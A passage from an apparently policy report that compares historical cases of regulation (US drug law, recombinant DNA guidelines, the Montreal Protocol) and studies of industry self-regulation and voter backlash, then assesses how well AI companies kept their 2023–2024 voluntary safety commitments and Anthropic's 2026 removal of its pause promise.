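The Act contained few specific requirements to make companies comply, and the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs* says new technology and adverse court decisions soon made it obsolete. In 1911, for example, the Supreme Court held that the ban on misbranding covered false statements about what a medicine contained but not false claims that it cured a disease. Congress banned false medical claims the following year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, which was difficult.

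By 1933 the bureau had become the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and was asking for a new law. According to the FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, the agency wanted quality standards for food, control over advertising, authority over cosmetics and medical devices, and a clearer right to inspect factories. Its staff assembled an exhibition of dangerous and worthless products, all of them legal, which a reporter named the "American Chamber of Horrors". Even so, the bill made little progress in Congress for five years.

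In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company in Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Nobody had tested the product for safety, and no law required anyone to. Akst (2013), in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, counts the deaths of 71 adults and 34 children, while the FDA puts the total at 107. FDA inspectors tracked down most of the remaining bottles but could seize them only because Massengill had called the product an elixir. That word implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't, so the label was false.

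President Roosevelt signed the replacement law in June 1938. It authorised the FDA to inspect factories and to demand evidence that a new drug was safe before the manufacturer sold it. However, manufacturers didn't yet need the agency's approval, and could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally sixty days.

The FDA used this power in 1960 and 1961 to keep thalidomide off the American market. Doctors elsewhere prescribed the sedative to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the American manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period. But the manufacturer had also given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors to try on patients, which it could do because the law hardly regulated experimental use. The EU's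 AI Act has a similar gap for testing before release.

When the thalidomide story broke in the United States in 1962, Congress was considering a bill from Senator Estes Kefauver. The bill had grown out of hearings on drug prices and had since been weakened considerably. Within months, Congress passed stricter amendments. These required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. They also generally required researchers to obtain patients' consent to trials.

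The agency had already done a lighter version of each job before Congress gave it a harder one. In 1906 the bureau could identify what was in a sample. By 1938 the FDA had inspectors across the country and three decades of experience in court, and by 1962 its staff had been reviewing safety data for 24 years. Even then the new task strained it. Congress told it to check whether the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 worked, and the review took more than twenty years.

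This history fits the argument that organisations gain capability in small steps. It gives less support to delaying mandates until institutions are ready, because the FDA developed its abilities by enforcing a law, even a weak one. The weak law also didn't permanently prevent a stronger one. The FDA used the law's failures as material for its exhibition, although the new bill passed only after a poisoning. The FDA had sought a new law for over four years before the elixir went on sale, so in this case people died because of the delay.

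### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease, for instance by putting genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

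The pause lasted until about 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that "the standards of protection should be greater at the beginning" and change as scientists learned more. They also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

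The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American work of this kind, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on exit. They also required weakened bacteria for some experiments. At the middle of three levels of biological protection, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money, who could lose their grants for violations. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the research they funded.

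In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson explains why, as NIH director, he issued the guidelines before finishing the environmental review that federal law seemed to require. The voluntary terms agreed at Asilomar had worked, but after little more than a year they were, he writes, "losing their hold on the scientists", and some communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves.

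The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, did pass its own rules. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opposed the research, and the city appointed a board of residents to examine it. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The city council enacted nearly all of the board's recommendations in February 1977. The ordinance didn't drive biologists away, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

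Congress considered twelve bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to everyone, including companies. They ranged from licensing laboratories to halting all the research until someone had assessed the risk. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) records that one major bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, gave three reasons why the legislation lost momentum. First, NIH had broadened its advisory committee. Second, many scientists had come to think the risk was smaller than they had feared, partly because a June 1977 meeting of infectious disease experts found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated and experiments suggested that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe. Third, scientists lobbied hard against the bills and circulated reassuring results, sometimes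 before publication.

Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on the legislation, gives a more procedural explanation in *The Recombinant DNA Act*. He says the bills of 1977 contained so much administrative detail that each provision gave people something to argue about. He proposed a simple law that would extend NIH's safety standards to everyone for two years, with inspections and $5,000 fines, after which Congress would review the issue. Fredrickson personally called the proposal the most promising solution so far. Universities wanted the federal rules to override local ones, while environmental groups wanted cities and states to stay free to set stricter ones. This bill failed too, despite the short duration that makes sunset clauses attractive.

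The scientists' campaign was closer to pushback than backlash. They opposed a new statute but mostly accepted the safety standards, and new evidence supported at least part of their case.

The guidelines were difficult to change, even though they didn't bind anyone without federal funding. Fredrickson writes that they needed revision within six months, but he and his colleagues hadn't included a procedure for it. Hearings, lawsuits, an environmental impact statement and a long review by the health department kept them nearly frozen for two and a half years. The version that took effect in January 1979 allowed NIH to make changes by publishing a proposal, discussing it at an open committee meeting and then adopting it. NIH relaxed the rules several times over the next three years, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with the standard *E. coli* strain, which Johnson says about 80% of studies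 used.

In 1981 two committee members, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The following February the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a lighter version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By then the guidelines weren't costing the government much. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that NIH spent about $500,000 on them in 1980 and employed six people full-time to run them, though over a thousand others around the country did some of the work.

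NIH never had authority over private companies, and its main mission was to promote the research it was restricting. Most companies hesitated at first because they feared exposing trade secrets, but then said they would follow the guidelines. Voluntary compliance was easier because the rules were getting looser. NIH's power came from research grants, which the leading AI companies don't depend on, so a government can't gain power over them in the same way.

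### The ozone treaties

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but international talks moved slowly. The Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* says countries disagreed about the science and doubted they had the technology to respond.

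The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore required no cuts. Governments agreed to do research, monitor the ozone layer and work on controls together. The treaty was legally binding, but it required so little that it was soft law in the broad sense Abbott and Snidal use. Soon afterwards, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. Developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers. According to the EPA, the American environmental regulator, new data then showed more damage than expected. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main substances by 2000. In 1992 they brought the dates for developed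 countries forward to 1994 for halons and 1996 for CFCs.

They could move this quickly partly because the Protocol lets the parties adjust the timetable for any chemical it already covers. An adjustment binds all the parties without ratification by each national parliament. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. The parties could therefore start with a modest target that more governments would accept, and tighten it when the evidence justified it. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) includes adjustments and amendments made as late as 2018.

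Chemical companies had opposed controls, but by 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits. It was developing substitutes, and a worldwide phase-out would create a market for them. Substitutes made the treaty easier to accept, but the expectation of regulation had also encouraged companies to develop them. DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when new American rules looked unlikely. If governments had waited for substitutes to be ready, they might have waited much longer.

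A country could have gained by staying out of the treaty and attracting CFC factories from countries that joined. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that, to prevent this, the parties restricted their trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement. A country that refused to join would lose customers and suppliers, which, in the terms of the racing models, made carelessness less profitable.

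Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage to the ozone layer and worried that the cuts would hurt their growth. They received extra time, generally ten years, and from the early 1990s money from a Multilateral Fund to help their factories switch. The fund also helped create the government offices that would carry out the rules. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) counts such offices in 143 countries. It reports that by 2011 the parties had cut their combined use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98%, and developing countries by more than 87%, mostly ahead of schedule. The obligation was set before these countries had the offices to carry it out, but the delay before it applied came with money and a plan to create them. The EU, by contrast, set dates for its high-risk AI rules that depended on standards, and those standards arrived late.

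The treaty still met some opposition. In 1995 Tom DeLay, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, introduced a bill to lift the American ban on making CFCs, but it did not pass. By then manufacturers had invested in replacements. Some of those replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to reduce in another amendment in 2016.

The problem was also unusually manageable. A few companies made most CFCs, and for most uses consumers barely noticed the substitutes. It is harder to replace a highly capable AI model with one that is equally useful but can't help with a cyberattack.

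### Comparing the cases

| Case | Institutions beforehand | Visible harm | Who felt the cost | Could the rule be adjusted? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | A working agency, but unreliable sensors and no laws on wearing belts | Over 50,000 road deaths a year, spread out and familiar | Most drivers, on every trip | Yes, but Congress acted first | Banned within 15 months; belt laws succeeded later |
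| Drug law | Chemists in 1906, inspectors by 1938, safety reviewers by 1962 | Two drug disasters, one mostly abroad | Manufacturers, and patients waiting for new drugs | Mainly through new legislation | Lasting and repeatedly strengthened |
| Recombinant DNA | A funding agency with expertise but no power over companies | None | Researchers | Barely until 1979, then easily | Guidelines lasted and became lighter; federal bills failed |
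| Ozone | National regulators in richer countries, and new offices elsewhere | The ozone hole from 1985 | Producers and industrial users, with help for poorer countries | Yes, by a decision of the parties | Nearly complete phase-out |

The interlock is the only case here in which the public felt the burden directly and daily, and the only one in which opponents got a binding rule removed outright. Putting the burden on companies instead does not always prevent a backlash, since the EU's due diligence directive did that and still provoked one. Road deaths were a visible harm, but they did not save the interlock. Americans were used to them, whereas the poisonings of 1937 were sudden and many of the victims were children.

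Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. The table has as many explanatory columns as cases, and it leaves out many other differences, such as which party was in power and how much money was at stake. The cases were chosen because they took their steps in different orders and left good records, so the one backlash among the four can't be used to estimate how common backlash is. Historians also write more often about dramatic failures and famous successes than about rules that worked moderately well or that officials quietly stopped enforcing.

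A larger problem is that nobody can observe the disasters that a safety rule prevents. No engineered microbe escaped and caused an epidemic in the 1970s, but the guidelines may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. The later experiments favour the second explanation for the standard laboratory strain, but they provide less evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which the guidelines prohibited. Fredrickson thought people might one day regard the whole affair as a "social aberration", but he still believed that scientists should respond to such uncertainty with the same caution.

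Other countries sold thalidomide and recorded what happened, which is the only reason we know that American drug law prevented a disaster in 1961. If an AI mandate prevented a catastrophe, there might be no such comparison, particularly if the catastrophe would have crossed borders. The harm from strict rules can also be invisible. Patients who die while a useful drug is awaiting approval don't appear in a list of regulatory failures, and economists have argued since the 1970s that the 1962 amendments delayed or discouraged many new drugs. A history that counts only visible disasters will therefore miss some of the harm from acting too late or too strictly.

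## Statistical studies and experiments on self-regulation and backlash

A study of thousands of factories or voters can sometimes distinguish between rival explanations when four histories can't. Most of the useful studies concern the environment. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so researchers can check whether companies kept their promises, and climate policies have given voters many chances to punish the politicians behind them. The findings apply to AI only as far as AI developers resemble chemical companies, or AI users resemble the Italian motorists studied.

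### Promises without penalties

In October 1989 the main American trade association for chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care. A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress, and no outsider had to check the grade. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

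King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of those companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

A simple comparison of emissions would mostly show that big plants pollute more than small ones. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they are, and estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year. The plant's score, in standardised units, is

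relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant counts as improving if its score falls from one year to the next. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

The companies that joined were dirtier than others of similar size in the same line of business. They then improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 points a year, a statistically significant difference equal to about 6% of the typical spread between companies. King and Lenox also used a stricter method that compares each company only with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference between members and non-members. The estimate was still negative but no longer significant, and it depended entirely on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made its members worse, and more confident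 that it didn't make them better.

After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could point to real progress even though the typical member was improving only slightly faster than before. One possible explanation, King and Lenox suggest, is that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, it may have reduced pollution by putting pressure on companies that had not joined.

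Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The main model also explains less than 7% of the variation in companies' improvement, and the codes covered more than toxic emissions.

Later research suggests that the measured effect of self-regulation depends heavily on which outcome is studied. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the fact that companies chose to join, and estimated that plants in the programme polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside it. But in a companion paper, they found that the programme had cut industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, AI companies'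 pledges should work best against failures that embarrass the developer or cost it money, such as a chatbot abusing customers, and worst against harm to third parties.

### What makes companies follow through

Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that individual companies have an incentive to cheat because the whole industry shares the damage when self-regulation fails. Each company can benefit from the industry's better reputation while others do the work of improving it. King and Lenox conclude that an independent, well-informed party may have to impose penalties.

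Their favourite contrast is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It is also a private industry body, but it had the backing of the federal nuclear regulator, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" in a phrase King and Lenox quote. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. As in frontier AI, there were few companies. Unlike AI companies, however, the utilities faced limited competition because of government regulation, so a careful utility didn't lose its customers to a careless one.

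Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested the effect of the regulator more directly. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities complied better afterwards.

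Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings are compatible because inspections and threats affect companies at different stages. Frequent inspections make it harder for a company to neglect a promise it has already made. A direct threat beforehand gives even unwilling companies a reason to promise, so the group that promises will include more companies with no intention of changing.

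Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments, so self-regulation did least for those that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement backed by penalties.

Neither the commitments nor the inspections were randomly assigned. Regulators may visit plants that are prominent or already improving, and a facility that volunteers without being threatened may have been planning to improve anyway, so these choices could explain some of the difference between facilities. The study also concerns promises to obey an existing law more faithfully, whereas AI companies have mostly promised to do things that no law required at the time, and the government had no inspectors to visit them.

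AI companies probably need surveillance too, which may be easier because there are few of them. A regulator can place staff in five laboratories more easily than in thousands of factories. A poor performer is also easier to notice among five companies than among 160, but only if outsiders have data to compare. King and Lenox had the factories' compulsory emissions reports, and they say such research would be almost impossible in many industries. Nobody could run the equivalent study on AI companies without a similar reporting duty, which is another reason to introduce disclosure rules early.

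The chemical industry eventually changed its programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King later listed the features of successful programmes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, including pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. All of this took more than a decade to develop in an industry whose production methods change slowly compared with AI.

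### Whether pledges weaken support for a law

Even a pledge that companies keep may do harm if it persuades people that a law is unnecessary. The regulatory-threat model assumes that voluntary action can have this effect. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this assumption in experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, groups whose support a new environmental law would often need. They recruited the activists with help from the Audubon Society, a bird conservation organisation.

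The experiments gave people information about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much regulation they still wanted. All three groups became less inclined to seek strict government rules, even when the companies' measures were relatively modest. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) describes a likely mechanism, that people come to see the private sector as managing the problem adequately. The result for activists and officials is perhaps the most important, since one might expect people who follow an issue closely to be harder to satisfy.

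The effect depended on how many companies took part. In the published article, it was strongest when every company in the industry joined, while in the 2017 working paper by Malhotra and colleagues, it appeared only when nearly all of them did. A campaign for a law has to respond to every pledge if even a partial programme reduces support, but if only a nearly unanimous programme does, one prominent refusal may be enough to sustain demand for the law.

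This finding should apply to AI better than most findings do. Pledges discourage regulation best when they are unanimous, which they rarely are in an industry with thousands of companies. The leading AI developers are few enough that they can easily all sign the same pledge, particularly if it has no penalties. The formal model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* gives a similar result, with self-regulation saving administrative costs but also causing delay.

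The effect may be weaker outside a survey. An advocacy group would reply that the pledge was inadequate, and journalists would report when companies broke it. People might also care less about a pledge months after reading about it than they do minutes later. Pollution is an old problem, and most respondents already had some idea of what government does about it. Opinions about AI rules are probably less settled, so they could be easier to change in either direction.

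Related experiments suggest how to counteract the effect. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein told some people about a plan to enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. Hearing about the plan made people less willing to support a carbon tax, including in a sample of people involved in policymaking. The effect disappeared when the experimenters explained how little the plan would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. People still supported the plan.

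Publishing what a pledge has achieved may protect support for a later law without requiring anyone to oppose the pledge itself. To study this for AI, researchers could tell participants that every leading company had promised to test its models, then tell half the participants that no outsider checks the tests or that a company can withdraw the promise. If support for a law recovered in that half, the danger to such support would lie mainly in pledges that nobody audits.

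### What came before carbon pricing

The best-developed theory of sequencing comes from climate policy. Most governments began with subsidies and other support for clean technology, although economists have long regarded a carbon price, either a tax or a market in emission permits, as the cheapest way to cut emissions. Jonas Meckling, Thomas Sterner and Gernot Wagner defend introducing this support before a carbon price in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (2017). They argue that early support makes clean technology cheaper and creates companies that gain from stricter climate policy, so a later carbon price costs less and has organised defenders.

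In *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), Michael Pahle and colleagues use Germany and California as examples to argue that governments should choose early policies for their ability to remove particular obstacles to later ones. The obstacles they list are high costs, opposition from those who would lose, weak institutions, and the temptation to leave the effort to other countries.

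In California, a coalition helped defend the state's climate law. In 2010, oil companies financed a ballot measure to suspend the law. Clean-technology investors helped finance the opposing campaign, and about 62% of voters rejected the measure. The vote took place when the law was vulnerable, after the state had adopted it but before the market in emission permits had started.

*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examined whether this order is common among the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found a consistent pattern of sequences leading towards carbon pricing. A working paper for the International Monetary Fund by Linsenmeier and colleagues found that all the countries that eventually adopted a national carbon price did so late in the sequence. If countries adopted their policies in random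 order, at least some should have started with a price, so the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

This sequence doesn't prove that the early policies helped. Governments might adopt carbon pricing late simply because it is unpopular. The sample also includes only countries that eventually succeeded, so it leaves out any that adopted the same early policies and went no further. The United States, for example, has subsidised renewable energy for decades without adopting a national carbon price.

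Sequencing doesn't guarantee survival either. Australia had required electricity retailers to buy renewable power for over a decade when its carbon price began in 2012, but a new government repealed the price two years later. In 2025 the US Congress cut back many of the clean-energy subsidies it had passed in 2022. The subsidies were supposed to create supporters who would defend them, but those supporters failed to prevent the cuts, even though much of the resulting investment had gone to Republican districts.

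The climate record gives little support to starting with voluntary pledges. The early steps in the theory are laws and public spending, which give someone a financial interest in the next step. A pledge to test AI models creates few such interests, and a disclosure law produces useful information but doesn't by itself make anyone richer. The closest AI equivalent to a solar subsidy would be public money for companies that test models, secure data centres or insure developers, since those companies would profit from a mandate. These companies would probably remain much smaller than the AI developers, whereas renewable energy grew into a large industry with jobs in many regions.

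The theory's cost argument seems more promising. If public funding made reliable tests cheaper and faster, a later mandate would burden developers less, even if the new testing companies never gained political influence.

### Visible costs and compensation

The studies of voters help explain why people turn against a rule. Milan's city government, led by the Democratic Party, announced in July 2018 that it would ban older, more polluting cars from Area B, a large zone of the city. According to Bocconi University's *The Distribution of Costs Will Make or Break the Green Transition*, the ban started in two stages, in February and October 2019. Lega, a populist right-wing party, strongly opposed it.

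Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, compared the votes of people whose cars were banned from the zone with those of people whose cars could still enter. The median owner of a banned car lost €3,750. These owners were significantly more likely to vote for Lega in later elections, by about 13.5 percentage points in the European Parliament election of May 2019. Some of them owned cars that the city would not ban until October. Their cars had presumably already lost resale value, but they could still drive them in the zone, so at least part of the backlash came before the rule applied to them.

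Owners of old diesel cars differ from other people in many ways, including income. Colantone and colleagues used several methods to account for these differences and got similar results. They also found no sign that the owners had turned against environmental protection in general. The owners seem to have objected to paying for it when their neighbours didn't.

Owners who received money from the local government towards their loss were not more likely to switch to Lega, which is the most useful result for legislators. The simplest explanation is that the payment prevented the backlash, but the payments were not assigned at random. Owners who applied may have been better informed or less hostile to the authorities to begin with. The comparison also covers a small group, so it could have missed a real difference.

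Canada's experience is less encouraging. From 2019 the federal government charged for carbon in fuel and returned about 90% of the money to households, so most were supposed to get back more than they paid. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues, in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), surveyed the same Canadians repeatedly before and after the charge began. Many didn't know about the rebate or underestimated its size. When the researchers told them the true amount, support for the charge did not rise and may have fallen, especially among Conservative voters. Opinions of the rebate followed party loyalty more than household finances.

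The carbon charge on consumers, which households saw at the petrol station, became politically impossible to defend. The government abolished it in April 2025 but kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters.

Compensation may have worked better in Milan because the payment was tied to a particular car, so the owner could see what loss it covered. Canadians paid a little more each time they bought fuel and received a separate payment a few times a year. People who don't connect the payment with the rule have no reason to resent the rule less. If this explanation is right, badly designed or late compensation can fail even when it is generous. An owner who has to wait two years for a grant may vote before it arrives.

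These findings depend on households bearing the cost, so, like the history of the seat-belt interlock, they are more relevant to AI rules that people would feel directly than to testing duties. For instance, if a rule would take away a chatbot that people use every day, a legislator could soften the reaction by letting existing users keep access to a substitute.

Rules on AI developers would cause losses mainly for a few very large companies, which can make themselves heard without voting. A government could compensate them too, for example by paying for tests, limiting the liability of companies that pass, or replacing many state rules with one national rule. A fixed payment can make up for a car's lost value, but it is much harder to compensate a company for months of losing customers to a rival, unless the rival has to obey the same rule.

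## What voluntary AI safety commitments delivered

When AI companies made their main safety pledges, they had no reporting duty like the chemical industry's, so audits of those pledges rely almost entirely on what the companies chose to publish.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

The White House commitments of 2023 had eight parts. Companies promised to red-team their models, share information about dangers with governments and each other, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Some of the wording was very loose. For example, companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without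 saying what would count.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to assess its models' risks before release and, where appropriate, during training. Each also promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strictest part, a commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. The companies agreed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields.

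The Seoul promise was worded much more strictly than anything in the White House text. But each company set its own thresholds, so a company could comply by setting them high.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from their wording. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 signatories on every indicator, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

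The average company met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 83.3%, and Apple did worst, with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, because both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. Inflection's score supports their explanation, since it also signed in July but met only 36.7% of the indicators, while the other six July signatories all met at least 66.7%. Those six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

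The individual indicators show which promises companies kept:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Red-team for every type of risk on the White House list | 2 |
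| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed risks, although such testing was the first commitment and probably the most important for safety.

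Companies best kept the commitment to identify AI-generated audio and images, with an average score of 92.2%. But half of the companies made no models that produced audio or images, so they got the points automatically. The other half averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The worst-kept commitment was protecting model weights, on which eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure can be right. No company met all three of the commitment's indicators, and even if the other five companies had each met two, the average would be about 21%.

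Scores like these can understate what companies do, because a zero means only that the researchers found no evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights.

The scores can also overstate what companies do, because they rest on the companies' own statements. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. All 16 companies earned a point for having a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but it isn't clear that they shared anything about risks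 there.

These errors probably affect some companies more than others. A large developer that publishes long technical reports will look better than a smaller one with the same practices, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups of signatories.

An earlier, less systematic check found a similar pattern. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, her article in MIT Technology Review reported more progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information and reporting to the public.

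### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to audit, since anyone can check whether a framework exists. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies that had published one. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had not.

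According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, six companies had published nothing, including Mistral in France and Inflection in the United States. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published narrower documents. IBM's summarised its existing practices without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung's was a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So at least 60% of the signatories, including the biggest American developers, kept the promise to publish.

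A company can publish a safety framework without giving outsiders a way to check whether it follows it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks on many criteria, including commitments to audits. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on external audits, with 90% for promising them annually. Anthropic got 75% for outside reviews about once a year, though the reviewers check only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures reduce the risk. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got 10% each. No company scored above 50% on internal audits.

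These scores measure the quality of a framework's text rather than the company's behaviour, so a company that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it would still score well.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It was an if-then commitment of the kind Karnofsky describes, with a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

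Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause development if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on publishing Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out Anthropic's goals for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

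The main reason was competition. Kaplan argued that stopping alone would help nobody if rivals kept going. Anthropic also said that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had seen a draft and told TIME that the change suggested methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm. A more basic objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would set a company back, which is usually when rivals are close, so an exception for close rivals removes most of the promise. When several companies are near the front, perhaps none of them ever has a significant lead.

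The new condition is also weaker than the one in Han and colleagues' racing model, where a team takes precautions if its rival has made the same commitment. Anthropic's condition depends on how far behind the rival is, so a rival's promise to be careful isn't enough.

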